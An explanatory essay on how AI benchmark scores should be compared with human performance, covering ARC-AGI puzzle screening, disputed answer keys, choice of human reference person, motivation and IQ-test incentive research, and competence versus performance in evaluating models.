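Retesting makes the screen more lenient. The foundation sent games that failed back to their developers for revision and could then try them on new people. Revision presumably made most games easier. But even if it did not make a game easier, a game that one person in five can solve would have an 86 percent chance of passing at least one of two rounds.

The middle column also shows why nobody can infer the average from the fact that every game passed the screen. Games that half the population can solve would pass at about the same rate as games that 80 percent can solve.

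### Why the foundation asks only for solvability

The screen is lenient by design, because the foundation is looking for problems that people can solve and machines can't, rather than measuring typical performance. Kamradt told Scientific American that artificial general intelligence will have arrived once nobody can find such a problem. If two members of the public solve a puzzle the first time they see it, that is enough to show that people can solve it without special training. In the foundation's view, this separates its puzzles from benchmarks that demand expertise beyond a doctorate, where a machine may fail only because it lacks specialist knowledge.

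*H-ARC* gives another argument for solvability. An average score varies with the pay, the time pressure and who signs up, so another laboratory could get a different average from the same puzzles. But once someone has solved a puzzle, no later study can overturn the finding that a human can solve it.

These are good reasons to screen for solvability. But Jilk also wanted to conclude from a low machine score that the machine lacks something people have, and for that he needed questions that people consistently get right. His conclusion is at least plausible if a machine fails the game that all ten players finished. But a machine that fails bp35 has done no worse than 12 of the 14 people who tried it, and nobody would conclude that those 12 lack general intelligence. Kamradt also said in the interview that "the average human can do these tasks", but that was before the main study of ARC-AGI-3,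 in which most players failed to finish 15 of the 25 public games.

### When people disagree with the answer key

An ARC puzzle normally has one right answer, although the foundation allows two attempts partly because some puzzles are ambiguous. Questions about everyday life are closer to what Jilk had in mind, and when the public disagrees with the answer key on those, it is less obvious that the key is right.

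Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, tested this on nine benchmarks that developers use to evaluate language models on common sense and social reasoning. They took 30 questions from each and put them to 117 people recruited online, who gave 2,685 responses. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with an answer, and the researchers converted these ratings into answers. On a yes-or-no question, for instance, any rating on the "yes" side of the midpoint counted as a yes.

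On average, people's answers agreed with the key 69.7 percent of the time. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88 percent, and on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, at 82 percent. It was between 68 and 73 percent on five benchmarks, 53 percent on a set of ambiguous stories, and 45 percent on judging whether a remark is supportive. Random guessing should have matched the key about a third of the time on that last task, because Ying and colleagues sorted the ratings into three categories. They take chance to be 50 percent, however, and so describe the result as below chance.

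Some of the disagreement comes from questionable answer keys. The key classifies the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. Other questions divided participants. The key marks "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" as ironic, and ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. Participants were often confident in such cases, which suggests that they understood the question differently and were not simply guessing.

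The 69.7 percent figure doesn't apply to questions in general, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics, such as humour and morality, on which people are likely to differ. The slider may also have produced some disagreements that a plain choice would have avoided, since ratings of 49 and 51 count as opposite answers. Still, only two of the nine benchmarks reached the 75 percent that Jilk wanted from an average question, although their creators presumably thought the answers were clear. Jilk's screening would have caught many of the disputed questions, because too few people gave the answer in the key. Without that screening, a machine would have lost marks for answering as most people do.

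## Which person should be the reference, and how much does the choice matter?

The same machine score can be better than human or clearly worse, depending on the reference person. On viable questions with an average human score of 80 percent, a machine has to score 80 percent to match that average but 100 percent to match the best human on each question. Jilk's reference person is "bright" and "motivated", and brightness accounts for much more of this range than motivation, at least among people who are already paying attention. An attentive person of average ability is the natural reference for a warning system like Jilk's, but testers need to measure individuals to report how that person does.

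### Typical adults and educated adults

Jilk suggested sampling from a broad population of adults who share a first language, and perhaps a nationality. Few questions would be easy for most people in a broader population, if only because of language, while questions that rely on local culture would pass the screening in a narrower one. He set no educational requirement and wrote of "most people off the street".

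Others prefer a reference person with more schooling. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten areas, including general knowledge, reasoning and memory storage, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. The test covers abilities that well-educated people often have, but not their combined expertise, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure human-level AI rather than the specialised know-how of a whole economy.

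Even so, hardly anyone may be able to get a perfect score. The sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. A chemist and an art historian can both be well educated and unable to answer each other's questions. If 80 percent of educated adults met the standard in each of the ten areas, and success in one area were unrelated to success in the others, only 11 percent would meet it in all ten. The real share would be higher because abilities correlate. The proxy assumption likewise requires moving from claims about questions to claims about people.

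Burnell and colleagues complain that existing proposals lack robust comparisons with human performance, citing this one as an example. They would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want a broad sample, but they limit it by age and education because they also want to know how a machine will cope with real situations. Those situations require abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and often sharpen through formal education.

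A machine that beat the sample median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' areas of cognition would be a much better all-rounder than the typical adult in the sample. They describe such a machine as matching at least 50 percent of the sample. That is true of each area taken separately, but few people beat the median in all ten. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of areas had a correlation of 0.5, 1 person in 11 would do so. If the areas were unrelated, about 1 in 1,000 would.

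### The best human at each task

People sometimes define artificial general intelligence as the ability to do anything humans can do, and take this to mean matching the best human at every task, a standard no single person meets. There is a reasonable case for such a high standard, because scientific discoveries and difficult operations depend on exceptional people, and a machine that only matched ordinary adults couldn't replace the exceptional ones. But Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, think this standard describes a weak form of superintelligence and has encouraged people to talk about "human performance" as if it were one number.

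Whether an AI is superhuman depends on whether it is compared with the average person, the average expert, or the best expert alive. *Superhuman isn't well specified* illustrates this with an AI that reads scans better than about 75 percent of radiologists. Since fewer than 1 percent of people are radiologists, this AI is also better than 99 percent of humanity, but about a quarter of radiologists still beat it.

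The best performer's score also depends on how many people are tested. If ability is normally distributed, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is nearly 3.9 above. A benchmark's creators could therefore raise the "human level" by recruiting more people. Burnell and colleagues also worry that it is hard to put an error margin on a maximum. In their most demanding example, a machine has to reach the 99th percentile in every area, though they note that beating the best person in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test.

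The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015) argued in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* that test problems for AI must be easy for people. Otherwise testers risk what he called the "superhuman human" fallacy, in which they set benchmarks that AI can't reach because reaching them is impossible. He proposed two sets of science questions, one for any ten-year-old in a developed country (such as "Is it possible to fold a watermelon?") and one for students who had completed high-school physics.

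For each task, somebody meets the best-human standard, so it isn't impossible in Davis's sense. But it has a similar defect when used to test general intelligence, because no single person meets it on every task. A machine's failure therefore wouldn't show that the machine lacks something people have.

### One number or the whole range

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault want benchmark creators to publish the full distribution of human scores in a representative population, and they reject the search for a single reference person. They also want creators to report how the scores relate to IQ, age, education and other relevant traits. They point out that a model scoring 20 percent better than the average person could be level with someone at the 60th percentile or ahead of geniuses.

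The normal model from earlier shows that this is a real difficulty. Suppose a machine scores 90 percent on a long set of questions, each of which 80 percent of people answer correctly. If the underlying tendencies to solve any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, the machine beats about 88 percent of people. At a correlation of 0.2 it beats 75 percent, and at 0.4 only 59 percent. Its rank varies this much even though its score and the human average are the same in all three cases.

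If a full distribution is impractical, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault would accept results from two people or groups at different points in it, with an honest estimate of where each falls. For a programming benchmark, these might be a competitive programmer and a smart person who has taken one coding class. Testing conditions should also be as similar as possible for people and machines.

This minimum takes little work and is surprisingly informative. In the normal model, readers can work out the correlation, and therefore everyone else's expected score, from the average score and the score of a person at one other known level of ability. If a benchmark reported a bright person's score beside its average, readers could judge the proxy assumption for themselves. The result would depend on the model being roughly right and on testing more than one bright person, since individuals have their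 own strengths and weaknesses.

### Does a reward raise scores?

Psychologists have studied motivation mostly by paying people to do well on intelligence tests. For more than a decade, the best-known result was that payment raised scores substantially. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments on 2,008 people in which researchers chose at random who would be offered a reward. The rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points. According to Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011), the gain was only about 4 points for people who started above average, but almost 15 for those who started below. On these figures, much of the gap between weak and strong test-takers might have been due to effort.

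That estimate is no longer reliable, because almost a quarter of the data that Duckworth and colleagues used came from a study that has since been retracted. In that study, published in 1978, the child psychologist Stephen Breuning and a co-author reported that rewards such as record albums and portable radios had boosted IQ scores. The US National Institute of Mental Health found in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in other research. Much later, the psychologist Russell Warne gathered evidence that the 1978 study was fraudulent too, and the journal retracted it.

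Without the fraudulent study, the average effect fell from 9.6 IQ points to 7.1 but was still statistically significant. The new analysis also found strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results more readily than dull ones. After an adjustment for this bias, the effect fell to 2.4 points and was no longer significant, and Duckworth and her co-authors retracted their paper in May 2025. *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (Retraction Watch, 2025) describes the new analysis and the retraction, and *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (Warne, 2025) gives the three estimates.

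Another reason to doubt that the original figure applied to Jilk's respondents is that only 2 of the 46 samples consisted of adults, as Gignac (2018) pointed out in *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort, but not intelligence test performance*. He gave 99 first-year university students a set of intelligence tests twice. On one occasion, students who scored in the top tenth could win $75. The students reported more effort when money was at stake, but their scores did not rise significantly on the five tests he could compare, which measured processing speed and working memory. With 99 people, the experiment had about a three in four chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a small one.

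Larger experiments suggest that incentives have a small effect on test scores. In 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac published three online experiments on adults, in which offers of money raised scores by the equivalent of about 2.5 IQ points. None of the three results was statistically significant on its own, and larger rewards did no more than smaller ones. Warne considers these experiments better evidence than the older studies, partly because Bates and Gignac registered their plans in advance. He was writing on the website of an online IQ test, whose owners have an interest in showing that motivation hardly matters, but the result is close to Duckworth's revised estimate, which supports his view.

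Money could have little effect on scores even if effort has a large one, if money hardly changes how hard people try. Bates (2025), in *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, tried to separate the effect of effort from that of money. He gave 500 adults a short test of spatial reasoning, then offered a random half of them £2 if they improved on a second version, which was more than the £1.35 they received for taking part. Before the second version, everyone rated how hard they intended to try. Because the offers were random, Bates could estimate the effect of effort itself from the changes in effort and scores that the offers produced. The offer raised intended effort, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was close to zero.

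Bates repeated the experiment with 1,237 people and a different measure of effort. An increase of one standard deviation in effort appeared to raise scores by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points, with a confidence interval from about −1 to 9 points. The effect is uncertain, since the interval includes both no effect and one almost as large as the original 9.6-point effect of a reward. Bates nevertheless concludes that effort doesn't raise cognitive scores.

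For Jilk's reference person, motivation matters to the extent that a reward would raise their score on viable questions. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.2, a person of average ability can expect to score 83 percent. A gain of 0.16 standard deviations, the final estimate in the retraction notice, would raise this to about 85 percent. The original estimate of 0.64 would have raised it to 90 percent. The revised estimate therefore makes motivation a minor problem for the proxy assumption instead of a serious one, at least for people who are already trying.

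Most of these tests had tight time limits, which leave little room for persistence. Bates allowed three minutes for ten questions. A person who refuses to give up might gain more on an untimed puzzle, but one experiment described by Gignac gives reason to doubt this. Borghans, Meijers and Ter Weel offered 180 adults up to €1 for each correct answer to questions like those in IQ tests. People spent longer on the questions when the pay was higher, but did not get significantly more of them right.

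### How careless respondents lower the mark

The experiments compare people who try with people who try a little harder, so they provide little evidence about people who hardly try at all. Even Warne accepts that a bored person who answers at random will do terribly. If some of the people who screen questions for Jilk answer at random, they make every question look harder than it is.

Suppose that a share $c$ of respondents type anything to collect their payment and get nothing right, and that a share $q$ of the others answer correctly. The success rate that the tester sees is then

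$$p=(1-c)\,q$$

If one respondent in ten is careless, a question that 89 percent of attentive people can answer will be answered correctly by only about 80 percent of all respondents. A machine that scores 82 percent on such questions appears to outperform people, but it is 7 points behind attentive people. The distortion is smaller on multiple-choice tests, because careless respondents sometimes guess correctly.

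Carelessness also changes which questions pass the screening. With one careless respondent in ten, Jilk's preferred range of 75 to 90 percent corresponds to about 83 to 100 percent among attentive people. The tester would throw out a question that 80 percent of attentive people can answer and keep one that nearly all of them can. Jilk set an upper limit to exclude very easy questions, because a system with trivial abilities might answer them and look human. Careless respondents therefore help the machine by lowering the mark on any given set of questions and by letting easier questions into the set. In a warning system, this would lead to a false alarm rather than a missed one, which is safer but could still damage the test's credibility.

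Testers can include attention checks, which are simple questions that anyone who reads them will get right. In Bates's experiment, 500 participants had to correctly state the bonus they had been offered, and all of them did. This is encouraging, but people have a particular reason to read a message about their own pay. Strict checks may also remove poor readers along with careless ones, which would make the remaining sample unusually able.

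Rewards for correct answers can also encourage people to skip hard questions, as on ARC-AGI-3. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault argue that people skipped puzzles that looked difficult on ARC-AGI-2, where wrong answers carried no penalty, so the published human score of 66 percent applies only to puzzles that looked easy. They conclude that a fair average lies between 0 and 66 percent.

The objection is sound in principle, but that range is too pessimistic. Viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping inflates the average only if people skip within five seconds. Someone who studies a puzzle for half a minute and moves on adds a failure, which lowers the average. Chollet and colleagues also observed that most participants worked through the puzzles in order, as instructed, and only occasionally went back to one they had not solved.

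### Who counts as bright?

A tester needs a way to identify bright people that doesn't depend on the test itself. Otherwise, the bright person is whoever got the highest score, and the claim that bright people do well on the test is true by definition.

Measured reasoning ability looks like a good guide to how well someone will do, at least on ARC. In a 2026 validation study of 100 people, scores on ARC puzzles correlated at 0.63 with scores on a test of figural reasoning, in which people find the rules behind patterns of shapes. With that sample size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.74. At 0.63, a person one standard deviation above average in figural reasoning would, on average, score 0.63 standard deviations above average on ARC, and would have about a four in five chance of beating the average ARC score.

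This supports the assumption that people who are bright by another measure do better on novel questions. But figural reasoning tests closely resemble ARC, since both use abstract shapes and hidden rules. ARC scores might well correlate less with vocabulary scores, and figural reasoning scores might well correlate less with performance on Jilk's questions about locked doors and characters in stories.

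In the ARC-AGI-2 results, nothing participants reported about themselves, including their occupation, was clearly related to how well they did. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving and not specialised skills. The result appears to conflict with the earlier finding, but the two are compatible if what people report about themselves is a poor guide to how well they reason. With 407 participants, a correlation much below 0.1 would probably have gone unnoticed. If reasoning ability correlates at 0.63 with ARC scores, and background affects those scores only through reasoning ability, then background could correlate with reasoning at up to about 0.15 and still show no clear relation to the scores.

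A tester who wants a bright reference person should therefore select one with a reasoning test rather than by CV or education alone. The ARC-AGI-2 results give no reason to think that professional or technical training makes someone better at unfamiliar visual puzzles, even though a well-educated adult will know more chemistry than other people.

In an informal test, Gaboriault, one of the critics, tried the first 13 puzzles of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set and solved them all, with two attempts allowed at each. If his chance on each puzzle had been 60 percent, the human average in the launch announcement, his chance of solving all 13 would have been about 1 in 770. He is not a random member of the public, and 13 puzzles are a small sample. He and Lenthall-Cleary use the result to argue that ARC-AGI-2 can't distinguish between people at the upper end. But he came nowhere near a perfect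 score on Starburst, their own test, in which players spend roughly 5 to 50 hours working out the physical laws of a fictional universe. His ARC-AGI-2 result bears on the proxy assumption because it is one more sign that an average can be far below what a bright, interested person would score.

### How far one machine score moves

The table compares a machine that scores 85 percent with different reference people. It uses the normal model with a correlation of 0.2 and a long set of questions, each with a success rate of 80 percent. In the rows with a reward, the person's ability is 0.16 standard deviations higher.

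| Reference | Expected score | Machine with 85% is |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 80% | 5 points ahead |
| Person of average ability | 83% | 2 points ahead |
| Person of average ability, with a reward | 85% | Level |
| Half a standard deviation above average | 88% | 3 points behind |
| One standard deviation above average | 93% | 8 points behind |
| One standard deviation above average, with a reward | 94% | 9 points behind |
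| Two standard deviations above average | 97% | 12 points behind |
| Best human on each question | 100% | 15 points behind |

The machine in this example does better than about 58 percent of people. With Jilk's proxy, it would be 5 points ahead of the reference person, but if that person is one standard deviation above average and motivated by a reward, the machine is 9 points behind. Nearly all of this difference comes from the person's brightness. The well-educated adult of Hendrycks and colleagues might belong in the row for half a standard deviation, but this is a guess, because the right row depends on how strongly education correlates with success on everyday questions.

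The choice of human reference matters even more for real machine scores on harder tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2. That roughly matches the average tester's score, which *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates at about 53 percent. But it is 7 points below the human average in the launch announcement and 47 points below the panel score on the leaderboard.

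Given the same scores, the choice of reference can also change the date at which machines reach human level by more than two years. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places models and groups of people on the same capability scale. On technical and scientific benchmarks, the leading models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. However, these benchmarks require specialist knowledge, so the gap between the average person and the expert is much wider than it would be on questions that most people can answer.

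## Must a machine with similar capabilities match a person?

A machine with capabilities similar to a person's should usually match a person on viable, novel questions, but it may not if it lacks experience that people share or if the test format hides what it can do. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the machine lacks a human capability. Repeated failure on questions that most people get right is much stronger evidence, and the matching argument is most useful for showing that a machine lacks a capability in this way.

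### The argument in full

The matching argument depends on two assumptions that are easy to overlook, about what the machine knows and about the format of the test. With both included, it goes like this:

1. Every question in the set is viable and novel.
2. People do well on such questions by applying their cognitive capabilities to background knowledge that nearly everyone in their population has.
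3. The machine has cognitive capabilities similar to people's.
4. The machine has the same background knowledge.
5. Nothing in the format of the test prevents the machine from showing what it can do.
6. Therefore, the machine should score about as well as people do.

The claim that a machine with similar capabilities would match a person is of little use as a prediction, because a tester who already knew the capabilities were similar would hardly need the test. It is more useful in reverse, because if the machine scores far below people on viable, novel questions, then its capabilities differ from theirs, its knowledge has gaps, or the test's format hindered it. Jilk concludes that the system is missing something cognitive, but this follows only if the tester can rule out the other two explanations.

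The failure also has to be broad. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.2, a person of average ability misses 17 of 100 questions that 80 percent of people can answer, so a machine could miss a few of them and still do as well as an average person. Only about 1 person in 100 would score below 40 percent, so a machine with such a score is well outside the normal human range. A person might also score that low for a reason unrelated to ability, such as not having her reading glasses.

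Jilk wants observers to lose a lot of confidence in a system after a bad result and gain only a moderate amount after a good one. Suppose an observer thinks a system has a 20 percent chance of having human-level capabilities. Suppose also that a system with them would pass 95 percent of challenges, and a system without them 30 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the observer's estimate from 20 to 44 percent, and a failure lowers it to about 2 percent. But if missing experience and awkward formats cause even capable systems to fail 30 percent of challenges, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 10 percent. Much of the dispute about the matching argument is in effect about how often capable systems would fail.

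### What "similar" has to mean

If "similar capabilities" means scoring about as well as people on viable, novel questions, the argument reduces to the tautology that a machine that scores as well as people scores as well as people. It could be revised to claim that a machine that has matched people on earlier sets of questions should match them on the next one. That is a prediction, but it relies on the machine's track record, not its capabilities.

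If "similar" means equally capable in general, the argument can fail. If people and a machine can each answer 500 questions from a varied pool of 1,000, they are equally capable by this measure, even if only 250 of the questions they can answer are the same. But if testers then keep only the 500 questions that people can answer, people score 100 percent and the machine scores 50 percent. Keeping only the questions that the machine can answer would reverse the scores. Viable questions favour people because testers choose them for being easy for people.

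Actual AI systems have uneven abilities, which The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes with the term in its title. In its example, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of them are smaller than average. The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that such irrelevant details substantially lowered the scores of every model they tested. A model that matches a person on ordinary arithmetic problems could therefore do worse than that person when the problems include irrelevant details.

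The argument works best if "similar" means the machine has each of the major cognitive capabilities that people have, at roughly human strength. Jilk's description of a system with "all the major cognitive capabilities of humans" comes close to this. On this reading, a machine can't make up for poor spatial reasoning with brilliant arithmetic. But nobody has an agreed list of these capabilities, so a tester could explain any failure by inventing a capability the machine must lack. To prevent this, testers should name the capabilities before they see the results, as Burnell and colleagues do with their ten areas of cognition.

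### Questions that may require a human life

A machine might have all these capabilities and still miss questions because it has not lived as a person. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, made this point with a parable about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats would fail. The philosophers accept that "failing the Test proves nothing", which is the opposite of what Jilk wants to conclude from failure. French thought the Turing Test had the same defect, because it detects only intelligence as humans practise it.

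French's evidence was a set of questions he called subcognitive, whose answers depend on unconscious associations from a lifetime of experience. For example, a candidate might be asked to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, dry leaves as a hiding place, or pens as weapons. The questioner would first put 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people, then identify as human whichever candidate gave ratings closer to their average. French argued that a machine could not match people across so many questions unless it had experienced the world as they do. He also thought nobody could exclude these questions as unfair, because people use the same associations to make analogies and to sort things into categories.

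Jilk's screening also begins by polling people. If a rubric gave credit for any rating within two points of the average, many of French's questions might well be viable, and the ones with invented words would be novel. A machine could then fail viable questions because it has no human past.

This objection is weaker against most of Jilk's own questions, because they call for a good answer rather than a typical human reaction. For the question about the pen, either "as a weapon" or "as a bookmark" would do. To answer it, a machine needs some knowledge of pens, but not of how dangerous people think they are.

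In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) agreed with French that the Turing Test was too strong but denied that a machine needed human experience to answer French's questions. He used a simple program that measured how often words appeared near each other in about 350 million web pages. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rated banana peels as musical instruments at 1, radios at 4 and coconut shells at 10. It also rated "Flugly" at 10 as a name for a teddy bear and at 1 as a name for a glamorous actress.

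These ratings look sensible, but some had little evidence behind them. For the actress, the program searched for any word beginning with "Flu", and the only page it found was about a milk advertising campaign, where "actress" appeared near "Fluid". Two of its five smell ratings were defaults, because it had found nothing relevant.

French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the method on new questions, and it did poorly. The program rated lawyers as slightly more like kangaroos than like slimeballs, whereas 26 students thought slimeballs a very good match. It also chose John as the best of 20 names for a mother. These failures count more against the program than against Turney's general point, because plenty of text makes it clear that mothers are women, and a better program could learn this from it. Turney's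 point is stronger for language models, which learn far more from text than which words appear together.

French and Labiouse also argued that a clever questioner could try her questions on the program beforehand and keep only the ones it got wrong. This method would expose any machine with a weakness, but it could also make a person look like a machine. Suppose a person of average ability answers 1,000 questions, each of which 80 percent of people get right. She misses about 170. If a tester keeps 100 of those, she has scored zero on the resulting set, while other people still average about 80 percent. Nobody would conclude that she lacks human cognition. Jilk reasonably invites sceptics to look for weaknesses, but sceptics who suspect one should write new questions about it and report the results on all of them.

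In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) conceded that computers with enough recorded data could answer many questions about people's reactions and feelings, but he made an exception for questions about the body. In one example, the reader puts both palms together, folds down the middle fingers until their knuckles touch, and then tries to part each remaining pair of fingers. People find they can't separate their ring fingers. This question would probably pass Jilk's screening, since it takes a few seconds and most people would get the same result. It is no longer novel, because French published the answer, but he thought there were countless others like it.

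French considered such facts irrelevant to intelligence and advised accepting that machines wouldn't know them. How much they matter to a score depends on how many of them are in the test. Suppose a machine matches the human average of 80 percent on all other questions and misses every question about bodily experience. If these make up a share $b$ of the set, its score is

$$80\,(1-b)\ \text{percent}$$

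When one question in ten is about bodies, the machine scores 72 percent. Its score would fall to 40 percent only if half the questions were about bodies. French's objection therefore explains a small gap between a machine and people well, but it explains a broad failure poorly unless the tester has filled the set with such questions.

### What people bring to a new game

People also rely on experience when a problem looks entirely new. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured this reliance by making familiar knowledge useless. They built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and hostile creatures, but they did not tell players the goal. They then made versions with different pictures or controls but the same underlying structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 online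 workers played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | About 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | About 3 minutes |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
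| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| No visual cues about objects | 20 minutes |

Without any visual cues about objects, people took 11 times as long as in the original version and died about 40 times on average, up from about 3. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes may be too low, since the people who quit would probably have been among the slowest.

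The knowledge that helped players most was also the most basic, namely that a distinct object is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Infants show signs of both ideas within their first few months, so adults are unlikely to notice using them. People's apparently general ability to solve new problems is therefore partly knowledge of what the world is usually like.

Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a learning program that started with no such knowledge. On a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 when the researchers replaced the familiar pictures. The program needed about 4 million in both cases, which is about 600 times as many as people needed without the familiar pictures. Those people still knew about gravity and arrow keys, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their remaining advantage came from learning faster.

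Human expectations can also mislead people. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess and the researchers hid rewards elsewhere. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went directly to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. A tester who kept only the games that people do well on would discard this one, so this kind of screening selects new problems on which human expectations help.

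A machine that learned as well as a person but started with different expectations would do worse on viable problems, at least at first. Jilk could fairly answer that a machine with no idea of objects lacks something important in a world full of them. But the machine may lack knowledge rather than the ability to reason.

### The locked door, for a system without a body

Jilk generally answers objections about experience by saying that a capable system will learn common background knowledge "through reading and exposure". He adds that nobody can cleanly separate human capabilities from that knowledge, so a comparison with people has to include both. His question about how "you" can enter a locked house tests this reply well because it is about getting a body into a building.

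A system that has read a great deal but has never had a body must first work out that "you" means a person who is allowed to be in the house. The true answer "I can't enter a house, because I have no body" would probably score nothing. The system must then recall that keys open locks, that neighbours sometimes keep spares, and that houses have windows and back doors. Finally, it must choose a way in that a person could use, such as a window but not a letterbox.

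People write about all these things, and the system needs only one acceptable answer. "Ask a neighbour for the spare key" should satisfy any sensible rubric. Jilk's reply therefore works for this question. A system that had read widely and still couldn't answer would be weak at learning from what it reads or at applying it.

The reply is weaker when the answer depends on things people rarely write down. Suppose the tester adds a drawing of an open upstairs window above a flat-roofed shed. The ladder on the grass is long enough to reach the shed roof but not the window. A person can imagine climbing onto the shed and stepping through the window. The system has to compare lengths in the drawing and know how far a person can climb or reach.

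Jilk suspected that a system would need a real or simulated body during training to learn the spatial reasoning that some questions require. If he is right, a low score would correctly reflect that a system trained without a body lacks this capability. Otherwise, the system could learn to answer these questions without one. Lacking a body therefore excuses failure only on questions like the one about ring fingers, which depend on a fact about human anatomy that a system could not work out by reasoning.

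A tester who wants to know why the system failed can change the question and try again.

| Change to the question | If the system now succeeds, it probably |
|---|---|
| Explain what ladders and sheds are | Lacked the knowledge |
| Describe the drawing in words, with heights | Couldn't read the drawing |
| Replace "you" with "a person" | Misunderstood the question |

If none of these changes helps, poor spatial reasoning becomes the most likely explanation.

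Jilk's reply also assumes that the system has had the chance to learn, and he accepts that some failures may only mean that developers have not trained a system broadly enough. When a test is meant to serve as a warning, a low score caused by ignorance is much less reassuring than one caused by an inability to learn, because developers could supply the missing knowledge in the next round of training.

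### When the format hides an ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability being tested.

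Researchers who study animals and infants have made this mistake before. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe experiments on whether dogs understand that hidden objects still exist. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the reward, so researchers concluded that dogs couldn't track hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and results from other tasks now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

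The psychologist Jean Piaget similarly observed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that many later researchers disagreed, since the babies may have known the toy was there but forgotten to look for it or been unable to coordinate the movements.

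Language models have difficulties of their own. They process text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. This can cause errors in sums with large numbers, such as 100,100,100 plus 999,999. Voudouris and colleagues report that models do much better when numbers are split into tokens from right to left. The models could do the arithmetic, but the usual way of splitting the numbers hindered them.

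Whether a model matches people on a test can depend on the format of the input. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles similar to ARC's but simpler. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1 percent when given the grids as rows of numbers but only 5.6 percent when given them as images. People, who saw images, solved 73 percent.

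On some image puzzles, o3 found the rule but drew the wrong grid. When it could also write and run code, it solved 29.2 percent of the image puzzles but correctly described the intended rule for 40 percent. Beger and colleagues found that models often misjudged the size of the grid in an image.

This matters for Jilk's protocol because all its questions are images. Jilk would count o3's result on images as a real failure, since his definition of cognition includes perception and he insisted that systems interpret complex images for themselves. He would be right that o3 lacked something, but a tester who concluded that it couldn't find abstract rules would be wrong, because its main difficulty was seeing the grids. A tester can sometimes tell from a low score that a system lacks a human capability without being able to tell which one.

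One remedy is to let the format vary. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, propose giving every subject the same task through an interface that suits it. They point out that people need this too. Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, seemed to be in a vegetative state until others realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that a more universal test should take a subject's best result over many configurations. If $S(\pi,\mu,\phi)$ is the score of system $\pi$ on task $\mu$ through interface $\phi$, and $\Phi$ is the set of fair interfaces, this can be written as

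$$S^{*}(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\phi\in\Phi}S(\pi,\mu,\phi)$$

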